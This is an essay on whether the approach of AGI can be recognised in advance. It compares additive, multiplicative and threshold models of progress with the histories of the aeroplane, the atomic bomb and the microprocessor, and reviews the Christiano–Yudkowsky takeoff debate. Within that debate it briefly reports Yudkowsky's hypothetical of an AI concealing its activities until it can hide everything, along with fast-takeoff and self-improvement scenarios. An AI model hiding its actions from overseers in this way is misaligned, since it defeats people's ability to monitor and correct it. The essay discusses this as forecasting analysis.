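# Can the early stages of building an AGI be recognised in advance?

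## What it means to judge progress toward AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, governments and investors want to know how close it is, but they disagree about whether they can judge this from the abilities of existing systems. Some think AGI may resemble the atomic bomb or a microprocessor, in that a project could be nearly complete with almost nothing to show for it because most of the work must be finished before anything useful happens. Others think weaker but useful versions of a technology almost always come first, so people will have years of lesser systems to watch before AGI arrives.

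The dispute is about how much warning there will be. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, and that governments would then have to prepare much faster. They advise officials to base different decisions on different kinds of evidence. Labour and education policy can follow observed changes in the economy, which leave time to adjust. Safety and security measures should follow what AI systems can do, since a dangerous capability can matter before anyone deploys it widely. This assumes that people can observe a capability early enough to act on it, which the atomic-bomb view puts in doubt. Overestimating progress can also do harm. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, is sceptical of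 current systems and warns that regulations based on a misunderstanding of them will be ineffective or harmful, and that investors who believe exaggerated claims will probably lose their money.

### A finishing line that moves

The term "AGI" has had several meanings from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could do the work of a human intelligence in essentially any operation. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's looser definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve new kinds of problem, but set no human level that a system had to reach.

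Later definitions measure the machine against different standards. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare it with a well-educated adult, leaving out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. Sarma and colleagues prefer to define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. A system with almost no long-term memory might do a great deal of paid work yet fall well short of a well-educated adult.

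These differences can affect a forecast more than anything else. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap partly reflects a real difference, because full automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. Wording probably also contributes, since rephrasing the same target can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when products put it to wide use; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

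The problem became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, that no test is generally accepted, and that nobody has measured Astra on several of the abilities researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in *Scientific American* the same month, Musser writes that AGI came years ago by some older definitions, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser the same. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely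 articulate but general. If AGI must be at least as capable as people as well as general, those early models do not qualify.

### Three questions inside one

Someone who asks how close AGI is may be asking whether anyone is building the right thing, how much of it they have finished, or how much time remains. People often answer one of these questions as if that also answered the others.

Chess shows why measuring progress and judging whether it leads to AGI are separate tasks. Roitblat recalls that in 1979 Douglas Hofstadter expected a program would need general intelligence to win at chess. The programs that did win searched through a tree of possible moves. Their progress was real and easy to measure, but it was mostly not progress toward general intelligence. Roitblat thinks the same of today's language models, because people still choose their training data, their architecture and how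 each problem is presented to them. He also claims that such models can only repeat insights that people have already published. That claim looks weaker than it did in 2025, because OpenAI says one of its internal models has since produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids. Mathematicians have yet to confirm the proof. One can doubt that language models lead to AGI without relying on Roitblat's claim about published insights.

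Hendrycks and colleagues measure progress toward AGI with a composite score that puts GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, at 57%. Even if their list of abilities is right, that score doesn't necessarily mean that 57% of the time needed to reach AGI has passed. The remaining parts may be the hard ones, or they may go quickly. Roitblat himself allows that general intelligence may be only a small step away once researchers have the missing insights.

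Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described progress both by forecasting a date and by listing missing abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he now expects AGI within two to three years, down from the five to ten he gave in December 2025. In April 2026 he said that continual learning, better memory and consistent reasoning were among the things still missing. These answers are compatible, because a person can believe that several essential parts do not yet work and that the people building them will finish soon. But someone who hears only the date will think the work is much further along than someone who hears only the list.

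### How finished parts turn into a working whole

Suppose an AGI needs ten parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1. The AGI's capability depends on how the parts combine, and there are three simple possibilities.

In an additive system, each part contributes its own share of usefulness whatever the state of the others, so half the parts give half the value.

In a multiplicative system, the quality of the whole is the product of the qualities of its parts. The economist Michael Kremer made this model well known with *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which describes production processes in which a mistake in any of several tasks spoils the result. Kremer defines a worker's quality at a task as the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker performs it. A worker with a quality of 0.95 preserves 95% of the value, and the next worker preserves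 some share of what is left, so the losses compound. The same arithmetic gives the chance that the whole works if the parts fail independently and every part must work. With ten parts of equal quality *q*, that chance is *q* to the tenth power.

In a threshold system, nothing works until nearly all the parts exist and are good enough, and then the whole system starts working more or less at once.

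The table compares the three for ten equally good parts, with the threshold set, arbitrarily, at 0.95 for every part.

| Quality of each part | Additive | Multiplicative | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% of full value | works 0.1% of the time | nothing |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.6% | nothing |
| 0.7 | 70% | 3% | nothing |
| 0.8 | 80% | 11% | nothing |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | nothing |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | works |
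| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | works |

If a team starts with every part at 0.5 and improves each by 0.05 a year, every part reaches 0.75 after five years, but the multiplicative system still works less than 6% of the time. It works 35% of the time after eight years and 100% after ten. The team had no breakthrough and never sped up, but to anyone who watched only whether the system worked, the decade would look like a long failure followed by sudden success.

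Some of that suddenness comes from how people choose to measure progress. The move from 0.1% to 0.6% in the first two years is a sixfold improvement, which would be clear to a team that could run the system thousands of times and count its rare successes. In proportional terms, a 1% improvement in every part raises the success rate by about 10%, whether the parts are poor or nearly perfect.

The number of parts in a system matters as much as their quality. If a system needs all its parts to work, and each works 90% of the time independently of the others, a system of three parts works 73% of the time and a system of thirty works 4% of the time. There is no agreed list of the parts of general intelligence, so a forecast would be very uncertain even with perfect measurements of the known ones.

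The three models disagree most when a single part is missing. With nine perfect parts and one at zero, the additive system delivers 90% of its value and the multiplicative system none. GPT-5 had such a gap in long-term memory storage. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) rescored it on the same abilities, and it got 58% by the ordinary average, 16% by a multiplicative average, and zero by its weakest ability. The multiplicative score is above zero only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Fourati concedes that the harshest rules wipe out meaningful progress. A rule that gives zero to a program many people found useful does not measure usefulness, though it might still measure distance from AGI.

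Such programs are useful partly because people supply the missing part. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this point against the idea that a machine must replace a person all at once. If a system needs ten parts, and nine of them each work 99% of the time but the tenth does not exist, the system never works alone. With a person who does the tenth job perfectly, it works 91% of the time. AI Impacts admits that people cannot fill every gap this way. For example, a human driver cannot gain a computer's speed while still doing the steering.

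Another reason is that most tasks don't need every part. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and suggest that a serious weakness in one will leave a system unable to do *some* of the things most people can do. If each part works 90% of the time, a task that needs two of them succeeds 81% of the time, and a task that needs all ten succeeds only 35% of the time. The same system can therefore look additive to someone who tries it on a mixture of small tasks and close to useless to an employer who wants it to take over a whole job.

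*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of interdependent steps. A firm can give AI several consecutive steps, sometimes including one that people do better. In this model, the gains depend on whether the steps AI can do are adjacent, and the returns to better AI do not always rise with its quality. A period of weak returns may therefore not help much in predicting what the next improvement will bring.

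The case for a true threshold in AGI is more speculative. According to AI Impacts, a precursor (an earlier system that contains much of a later one's technology) may be of no use to anyone, as half of a word processor would be. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that human abilities may have taken off only when many factors were each good enough, and that AI could likewise jump when the last factor is in place. Roitblat thinks that the discoveries AGI still needs may have no partly working form.

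AI Impacts doubts that AGI is like this. It argues that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a human, then humans are working examples of a lesser version. It also argues from incentives that if crossing a threshold would bring unusually large gains, developers will spend heavily to cross it early, until the cost offsets most of the gain. AI Impacts says this second argument is theoretical, and it leaves the whole question open.

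The commercial use of language models counts against the strictest threshold view, on which nothing short of AGI would be useful. It does not settle whether those models are precursors of AGI, since a chess program is also useful without being much of a precursor. A precursor can also have no use, as with a half-written word processor.

### Outsiders, insiders and people with a theory

How much warning people get also depends on whether they can see inside the project. Outsiders see only products. When every part of the ten-part system has reached 0.8, they see a machine that fails about nine times in ten and may reasonably conclude that the project is going badly. An insider can test each part separately and knows that all ten are well advanced.

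In AI, outsiders see even less, because companies do not release everything they build. OpenAI attributed its proposed Navier–Stokes proof to a model more capable than Astra, so members of the public who judged the company by Astra in September 2026 were not judging its best work. Burnell and colleagues note that developers often do not disclose the inner workings of new systems. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to track how much of their research AI now does, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be far less reliable. They also expect laboratories to hesitate because they worry about competitors, regulators and their reputations.

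Even with access, insiders need a theory of how the parts work together to judge progress. Two insiders who both measure each part at 0.8 can disagree completely if one adds the scores and the other multiplies them. The first thinks the work is mostly done. The second expects the whole to work 11% of the time if there are ten parts, and about once in eight hundred tries if there are thirty. If multiplying is correct, an insider who knew this and saw the ten parts improving by 0.05 a year could predict that a machine still failing nearly every time would work about a third of the time in two years.

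Roitblat argues that there are dozens of definitions of general intelligence but no plausible account of what produces it. Test results alone cannot fill this gap, because a system can get the same score with a general method or with one that works only on that test. This leaves AI insiders less able to judge progress than their access suggests, because they can see many parts but may not know which ones matter.

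Builders of earlier technologies have varied in how well they could judge their progress. For the aeroplane, the atomic bomb, the computer chip and earlier attempts at AI, we can ask how the parts combined, what outsiders saw, what insiders could measure, and whether anyone had a theory good enough to interpret the measurements.

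## What the builders of the aeroplane and the atomic bomb could measure

In November 1908 Wilbur Wright told an audience in Paris that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Two years later the brothers were flying. Wright said he had distrusted himself ever since and had given up making predictions.

Few people alive in 1901 knew more about flight than Wilbur did, which is why sceptics about forecasting like this story. But he made the forecast after a discouraging summer in which he could not tell what was going wrong. The brothers' 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes turned the opposite way from what they intended. They had calculated the lift from other people's figures for the pressure of air on a wing, and had begun to suspect that those figures were wrong.

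That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end, and compared about 200 small wing shapes in it. They also worked out that the accepted number for converting wind speed into pressure was about 50% too high. Their 1902 glider used the new data and produced the lift they expected. After they added a movable rudder and linked it to the twisting of the wings, they could steer. They made between 700 and 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902, the longest more than 600 feet.

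A year before the first powered flight, the Wright brothers had lift and control working together in a glider. Powered flight also needs an engine, but they could use a hill and a headwind instead while they tested everything else. From the glider's drag they could calculate how much thrust a powered machine would need, and they designed propellers and an engine to supply it. On 17 December 1903 the machine flew four times, and the longest flight covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

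Newspaper readers had been following a different project, run by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, with money from the War Department. In October 1903, reporters watched his flying machine fall into the Potomac. The *New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build one that worked. Langley's machine crashed again nine days before the Wrights flew. His project was the best funded in the country, but its failures were no guide to how far the Wrights, two bicycle makers in Ohio, had got.

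### Counting neutrons

The atomic bomb had no equivalent of the glider, because nothing the physicists built before July 1945 did even a small part of what a bomb does. But there was a quantity they could measure, and for most of the project they knew what value it had to reach.

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that uranium nuclei had split in two, a process they called fission. If each fission released more than one neutron, and enough of those neutrons split further nuclei, the reaction would keep itself going.

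Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University in New York, doubted that fission would lead to a chain reaction. The best-known account of his doubts comes from the recollections of Leo Szilard, a physicist who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted his colleagues to keep quiet about this one. According to Szilard, Fermi said early in 1939 that there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction might follow. When Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent.

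Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has cited this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The number is the same, but the wording makes Fermi sound as if he had found a reason why it could not work. By Szilard's account, Fermi was guessing how many neutrons a fission releases, which nobody had yet measured. By the spring of 1939, teams in New York and Paris had measured it and found about two or more. Fermi then spent the next three years trying to produce a chain reaction.

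Two neutrons per fission did not guarantee a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material. Uranium-238, the common form of uranium, captures many without splitting, and impurities capture others. Fermi and Szilard planned to set lumps of uranium in a large stack, or "pile", of graphite, which slows neutrons down. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium.

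The physicists summed up a pile's condition in a single number, the reproduction factor *k*: the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Suppose a small radioactive source feeds neutrons into a pile where *k* is 0.5. Each source neutron leads on average to half a neutron in the next generation, a quarter in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to two neutrons in all. For any *k* below 1, the total is

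1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*).

| *k* | Neutrons in all generations for each one the source supplies |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 7.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| above 1 | no limit, and the pile no longer needs the source |

A pile with a *k* of 0.99 is useless as a source of power. It multiplies the neutrons from a laboratory source a hundredfold, but the output is still almost nothing, and the reaction dies away if someone removes the source. However, a physicist with a neutron counter can easily detect a hundredfold increase, use the formula to calculate *k*, and see that *k* needs to rise by about 1%.

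Fermi's team also knew that, for a pile so large that almost no neutrons escape, *k* is the product of four quantities: the number of new neutrons produced for each one the fuel absorbs; a small increase from fissions that fast neutrons cause; the share of neutrons that slow down without being captured by uranium-238; and the share of slow neutrons absorbed by the fuel instead of by the graphite or its impurities. This is the multiplicative model with a threshold added. Purer graphite raises one factor, and better spacing of the fuel lumps raises another. The physicists could work on each factor separately and calculate how an improvement would change *k*.

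In the late summer of 1941, Fermi and his colleagues built their first large test pile at Columbia. It was far too small to sustain a reaction, but they could put a neutron source at the bottom and measure how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. From this they calculated that *k* would be 0.87 in an infinitely large pile of the same design. In a 1954 talk, Fermi recalled that this was bad but gave them a firm starting point. They now had to raise *k* by 0.13 to reach 1, and preferably a bit more.

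The physicists raised the pile's neutron multiplication factor mostly by using purer materials. According to Henry Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the ninth test pile used newly purified uranium oxide and in July 1942 gave the first value above 1, at 1.007. Arthur Compton, who ran the work in Chicago, had already predicted that still better materials would raise the factor to between 1.04 and 1.05. No one had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, but the physicists had experimental evidence that a large enough pile would sustain one.

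Fermi's team began building the full-size pile in November 1942, in a squash court under the stands of a disused football stadium at the University of Chicago. As they added layers of graphite, they measured the neutrons and plotted a quantity that would fall to zero when the pile could sustain a chain reaction. The plot indicated that this would happen at about the fifty-sixth layer, and they stopped at the fifty-seventh. On 2 December Fermi had a control rod drawn out a little at a time, and before each move he calculated where the neutron count would level off. In the middle of the afternoon the count kept rising without levelling off. The reproduction factor *k* was about 1.0006, and the number of neutrons was doubling every two minutes. When Fermi shut the pile down a few minutes later, it was producing about half a watt.

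### Two and a half years of factories

The Chicago pile's half a watt was barely enough for a torch bulb, and the pile could never have exploded like a bomb. A bomb has to work with fast neutrons, which requires nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium-238. It also needs a minimum amount of that material in one place, called the critical mass. With any less, too many neutrons escape, *k* stays under 1 and there is no nuclear explosion. The United States therefore had to build most of an industry before it could have one bomb.

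The Manhattan Project cost about two billion dollars, over 90% of which went on building plants and producing fissile material. Enormous factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the two forms of uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. In early 1944 these sites had not yet produced any bombs, so anyone judging them by that measure would have thought the money was wasted.

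The people in charge judged the work differently, by estimating when a bomb would be ready. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, which was about a year and a half too early. In December 1942, a few weeks after the Chicago experiment, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told President Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945 and were unlikely to be ready sooner. The first test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, sixteen days after the end of the period Bush had given.

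Some of this was luck, because the project ran into serious problems that nobody had foreseen. The first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944 and shut itself down within about a day. A form of xenon produced by fission was absorbing so many neutrons that *k* fell back below 1. The reactor recovered only because DuPont's engineers had cautiously built in about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. That year, physicists at Los Alamos also found that reactor-made plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons for the simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of metal into another. They had to develop a much harder method, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

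Even at Trinity, the scientists disagreed about what would happen, and they ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, bet on the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, and Edward Teller bet on 45,000. Rabi won with 18,000. But they were so sure of the gun design for uranium that they never tested a bomb of that type before the air force dropped one on Hiroshima. They could predict that a bomb would work and roughly when they would have one, but Oppenheimer's bet on its power was still off by a factor of sixty.

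### Silence and surprise

People outside the project had much less evidence. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to a discovery he had helped make in 1940. He found none, and the leading American and British physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and told Stalin so in a letter that April.

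Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun to withhold their papers in 1940, after Szilard had pressed them to for more than a year. But the missing papers were evidence only that someone was making an effort. When he wrote his letter, Fermi's team had not yet measured a *k* above 1, and the journals would have looked the same if the team had been stuck at 0.87. Soviet intelligence, which had obtained secret British reports the previous autumn, could better judge how far the Allies had got.

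After the war in Europe ended, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When news of Hiroshima reached them on 6 August 1945, Werner Heisenberg, who had led much of Germany's reactor research, at first refused to believe that it was a uranium bomb. He and his colleagues had thought they were ahead of the Allies, but their last pile, in a cellar cut into the rock at Haigerloch, had multiplied the neutrons from its source less than sevenfold, which gives a *k* of about 0.85 by the formula above.

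The German physicists had judged how hard the problem was by their own progress. Part of their difficulty came from a single bad measurement. In 1941 Walther Bothe tested graphite that was not pure enough and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, which left the Germans dependent on heavy water, a much scarcer material. Heisenberg also misjudged how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. On the night they heard about Hiroshima, he told Hahn that it would take something like a ton. About a week later, with no secret data but knowing that the Americans had succeeded, he worked out a far smaller and roughly correct figure. It seems he had never done the calculation carefully because he had not believed that a bomb was within reach.

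Working inside the project did not help people much in judging its progress if they did not know the theory. Most of the roughly 125,000 people who worked on it at its peak did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge, young women sat in front of the uranium separators and turned a knob whenever a needle drifted out of range. They could not have said whether the project was nearly finished or had barely started.

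### The pile one hour earlier

The aeroplane and the atomic bomb often come up in arguments about how suddenly AGI might arrive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known case for gradual arrival in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argues that when many people are trying to build something, somebody builds a slightly worse version first, because it is usually easier to build and almost as good. He therefore expects a slightly less intelligent AI to come before an incredibly intelligent one and to change the world nearly as much.

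Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even a four-year doubling would be hard to miss. But Alexander reports that Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which very powerful AI arrives without such a warning.

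In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky goes through the essay passage by passage. He grants that there will have been earlier systems, but denies that they have to be useful or to appear long before the final one. He writes that there was an almost critical pile in Chicago one hour before the pile went critical, and that the Wrights had built prototypes before the Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower.

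He offers several reasons why a near-complete precursor might have little effect. One is that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. He notes that chimpanzees share nearly all of our brain design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world, and that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions appeared a year before it. He also argues that the world itself contains thresholds. For example, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything.

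The argument that depends most on the nuclear case is about self-improvement. Christiano says that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops do not behave so smoothly, and compares neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. The arithmetic supports his point. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and no neutron source, then after ten thousand generations a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45 neutrons and a factor of 1.001 gives about 22 billion.

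Christiano replies that his claim is about what an earlier system can do, and that he doesn't much care what share of the technology it contains. If the final system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he says, then some system years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached that power first. He accepts that a single project may fail until someone adds one missing trick, and he thinks this happens all the time. But he doesn't expect it at the leading edge of a field where many well-funded teams have already made the easy improvements.

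Christiano explains the apparent counterexamples largely in terms of money. In a further instalment of the discussion (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), he says that AI could advance so fast at the board game Go because very little had been invested in it before. He treats the Wrights in the same way. In another instalment (Christiano, Ngo and colleagues), Rob Bensinger quotes his reply that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that flight became more like an industry as the Flyer improved. On this view, few people were working on flight because a first aeroplane was worth so little, which fits well with the Flyer's 59 seconds in the air.

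Yudkowsky thinks this assumes everyone already knows which path leads to AGI. He notes that large sums went into military research before 1942, but hardly any went into piles of graphite. Similarly, a trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive work happens outside the main line of research, where someone spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million.

The two disagree less about the bomb than they seem to, because Christiano accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. In his post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he explains why he would have expected an exception there. There are only a few kinds of stored energy, and nuclei hold vastly more of it than chemical bonds do, with nothing in between for an engineer to use. Nor could anyone have built a cheap, poor nuclear bomb first, because making the bomb weaker or less reliable hardly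 lowers its cost.

Christiano also argues that the jump was smaller in economic terms than it looks. By his rough figures, during the war and for some years after it, a ton of explosive force cost about the same to manufacture whether it came from a nuclear bomb or from ordinary explosives. With the cost of the Manhattan Project included, killing people with the bombs of 1945 cost about as much as killing them by firebombing, and nuclear bombs became roughly ten times cheaper only around 1950. He concludes that nuclear weapons took about four years to build and another four to pull well ahead of conventional ones. One reader objected that cost per ton leaves out what mattered to generals, since a single aircraft could now do what had previously taken a whole campaign. Others answered that the aircraft were slow and the bombs few, so the United States could not have done much with its four-year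 monopoly. This disagreement is about strategy rather than physics, and I find it hard to say who is right.

The critical pile explains less about the bomb's abruptness than Yudkowsky's use of it suggests. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that nobody knew it was important to concentrate the right kind of uranium until after fission was discovered, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if bombs had grown steadily more powerful over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Most of the jump came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and only a tiny part from the way a pile behaves near *k* = 1.

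On 2 December 1942 the pile was below the threshold in the morning and above it in the afternoon, so Yudkowsky is right about the pile. But Fermi's team had known since July that a large enough pile would work, and therefore had months of warning. The pile produced only half a watt and had no effect outside the squash court. The bomb affected the world two and a half years later, at about the time Bush had predicted. It was a long and fairly predictable project for people with the measurements and the theory, but sudden for everyone else. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the public may see no useful early version, but it does not show that the builders will be surprised too.

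Christiano wanted to settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky by making predictions, but they had trouble finding any that would do so. He complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without having said in advance what he expected. Yudkowsky replied that his view allowed for a large AI industry before the end. Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI was a pretty big deal in ten years but there was still no AGI, and Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised. So although Christiano predicted the commercial success of language models since 2021, Yudkowsky had not ruled it out.

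### How often technologies jump

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts went beyond individual examples by counting abrupt advances in technology. Its researchers collected technologies that might have advanced abruptly, found historical data on them, and extended the earlier trends. They measured each advance by the number of years it would have taken at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one metre a year and then rose by 150 metres at once, that would be a discontinuity of about 150 years. They called discontinuities of more than 100 years large.

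AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly produced a large discontinuity on at least one measure. One was the development of nuclear weapons, which brought a jump in explosive energy per kilogram equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in cost-effectiveness, the measure Christiano had used, though it considered the evidence weak. The bomb can therefore be cited for or against sudden progress, depending on whether explosive energy is measured per kilogram or per dollar.

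Many of the large jumps were in measures that few people had much reason to care about. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in 1918, sent its shells several times higher than anything people had launched before, but had little military effect. This fits Christiano's view that it is harder to leap ahead on something valuable that many others are already trying to improve.

The aeroplane is also on the list, but for the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919, sixteen years after the Wrights' first flight. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years but lacked the range to make the crossing. When one did, the journey time fell from several days to about sixteen hours. Anyone plotting the range of aeroplanes could have seen this coming, but not from the record of crossing times alone.

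AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its ten events in 38 trends do not show that about a quarter of technologies jump. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this problem by taking a broader set of technologies and judging whether each had plausibly had a discontinuity. He arrived at a rate of 24%. In his table, posted as a comment on the *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, he counts the Wright brothers as a big discontinuity because they were more analytical and capable than anyone before them. These are one person's quick judgements, but they are enough to show that sudden advances are not extremely rare.

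Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps as low as 5%. People have worked on AI for over sixty years, so they may already have found the easy gains. A jump at around the human level is also a narrower prediction than a jump at some point. Before the first nuclear explosion, there were good reasons to expect something extraordinary because the bomb relied on entirely new physics, whereas Shah could see nothing comparable ahead in AI. Yudkowsky would reject this last point, since he thinks general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what current systems do, and we cannot settle that disagreement by counting past inventions.

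It is also unclear what one would plot for AI. When Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that the speed of AI progress is measurable, Yudkowsky said obviously not, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested the computing power needed to do a fixed task, which falls as methods improve, or the quality of the results that a fixed budget buys. Both are measurable, and Yudkowsky agreed that the first would be worth having, but he doubted that it was relevant to anything important. Fermi's team, by contrast, knew that they had to raise *k* past 1 before any of their piles had come close.

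## Why a half-designed chip does nothing

A microprocessor is a clearer example of a threshold system than the atomic bomb. Its designers may work for years before they have anything that can run a program, whereas Fermi's first piles multiplied neutrons even though they could not sustain a chain reaction.

Designing a processor starts with a specification, which lists the processor's instructions and defines exactly what each one does. Engineers then write the logic in a language that looks like a programming language but describes circuits that all run at once. Software turns this description into a network of gates, which are small circuits of a few transistors each that combine ones and zeros. Next, engineers use software to produce a layout, which sets where every gate will sit on the silicon and how the wires will run between them. A factory makes a set of masks from the layout and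 uses them to print the circuit onto a wafer, layer by layer, over several months. Engineers can mount the chip on a board and see whether it runs only after all these steps are finished.

Suppose a very simple processor has reached instruction 7 of its program, which is to add the number in register B to the number in register A. A register is a small store inside the processor that holds one number. Five blocks of the processor have to work for it to carry out this instruction.

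| Block | Its job in this instruction | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter | holds the address, 7, then moves on to 8 | there is no address to fetch from and no next step |
| Memory access | fetches the instruction at address 7 | no instruction arrives |
| Decoder | turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right circuits | the instruction arrives and has no effect |
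| Registers | hold the two numbers and receive the sum | there is nothing to add and nowhere to put the result |
| Arithmetic unit | adds the numbers | numbers can move around, but no program can add, count or compare |

A chip with four perfect blocks out of five is therefore almost useless. The processor with no arithmetic unit comes closest to a partial result, because it can copy numbers from one place to another.

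The Intel 4004 of 1971, which most histories count as the first commercial microprocessor, had 2,300 transistors. Blackwell, an AI chip that Nvidia announced in 2024, has 208 billion, spread over two pieces of silicon that work as one. One omission could stop even the much simpler 4004 from working. When the first 4004 wafers came back from the factory at the end of 1970, none of the chips worked. Federico Faggin, who led the design, looked at them under a microscope and found that the factory had left out a layer. The next batch arrived a few weeks later and worked, apart from some minor errors.

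General intelligence might need memory, planning, learning and some way of deciding what matters, much as a processor needs its five blocks. A laboratory could then have excellent versions of most of them and still have a machine that does no general reasoning until it added the last one. Ben Goertzel proposes a similar idea, cognitive synergy, in which the parts of a mind achieve little until they work together.

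The half-written word processor is a software version of the same idea. AI Impacts mentions it in parentheses as a guess at what people mean when they claim that AGI cannot come in low-quality versions that still work. AI Impacts says it does not understand the basis for that claim well enough to relay it. Its other guess is that AGI may need so few insights, or such simple ones, that anyone with a partial version would soon have a full one. This second guess does not support the chip analogy, which depends on there being many parts.

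Whether half a word processor works also depends on which half it is. With only half its lines of code, cut off at an arbitrary point, it will not start, but a sensible selection of half its features makes a text editor, which many people prefer. Similarly, a chip whose decoder recognises only half of the planned instructions can still run any program that uses only that half.

### Testing a chip before anyone makes it

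During those years, chip engineers can check their work by simulating the circuit, because its logic description is precise. An ordinary computer works out what the circuit would do at each step, and the engineers compare the results with the specification. They can test the arithmetic unit this way months before anyone has finished the decoder.

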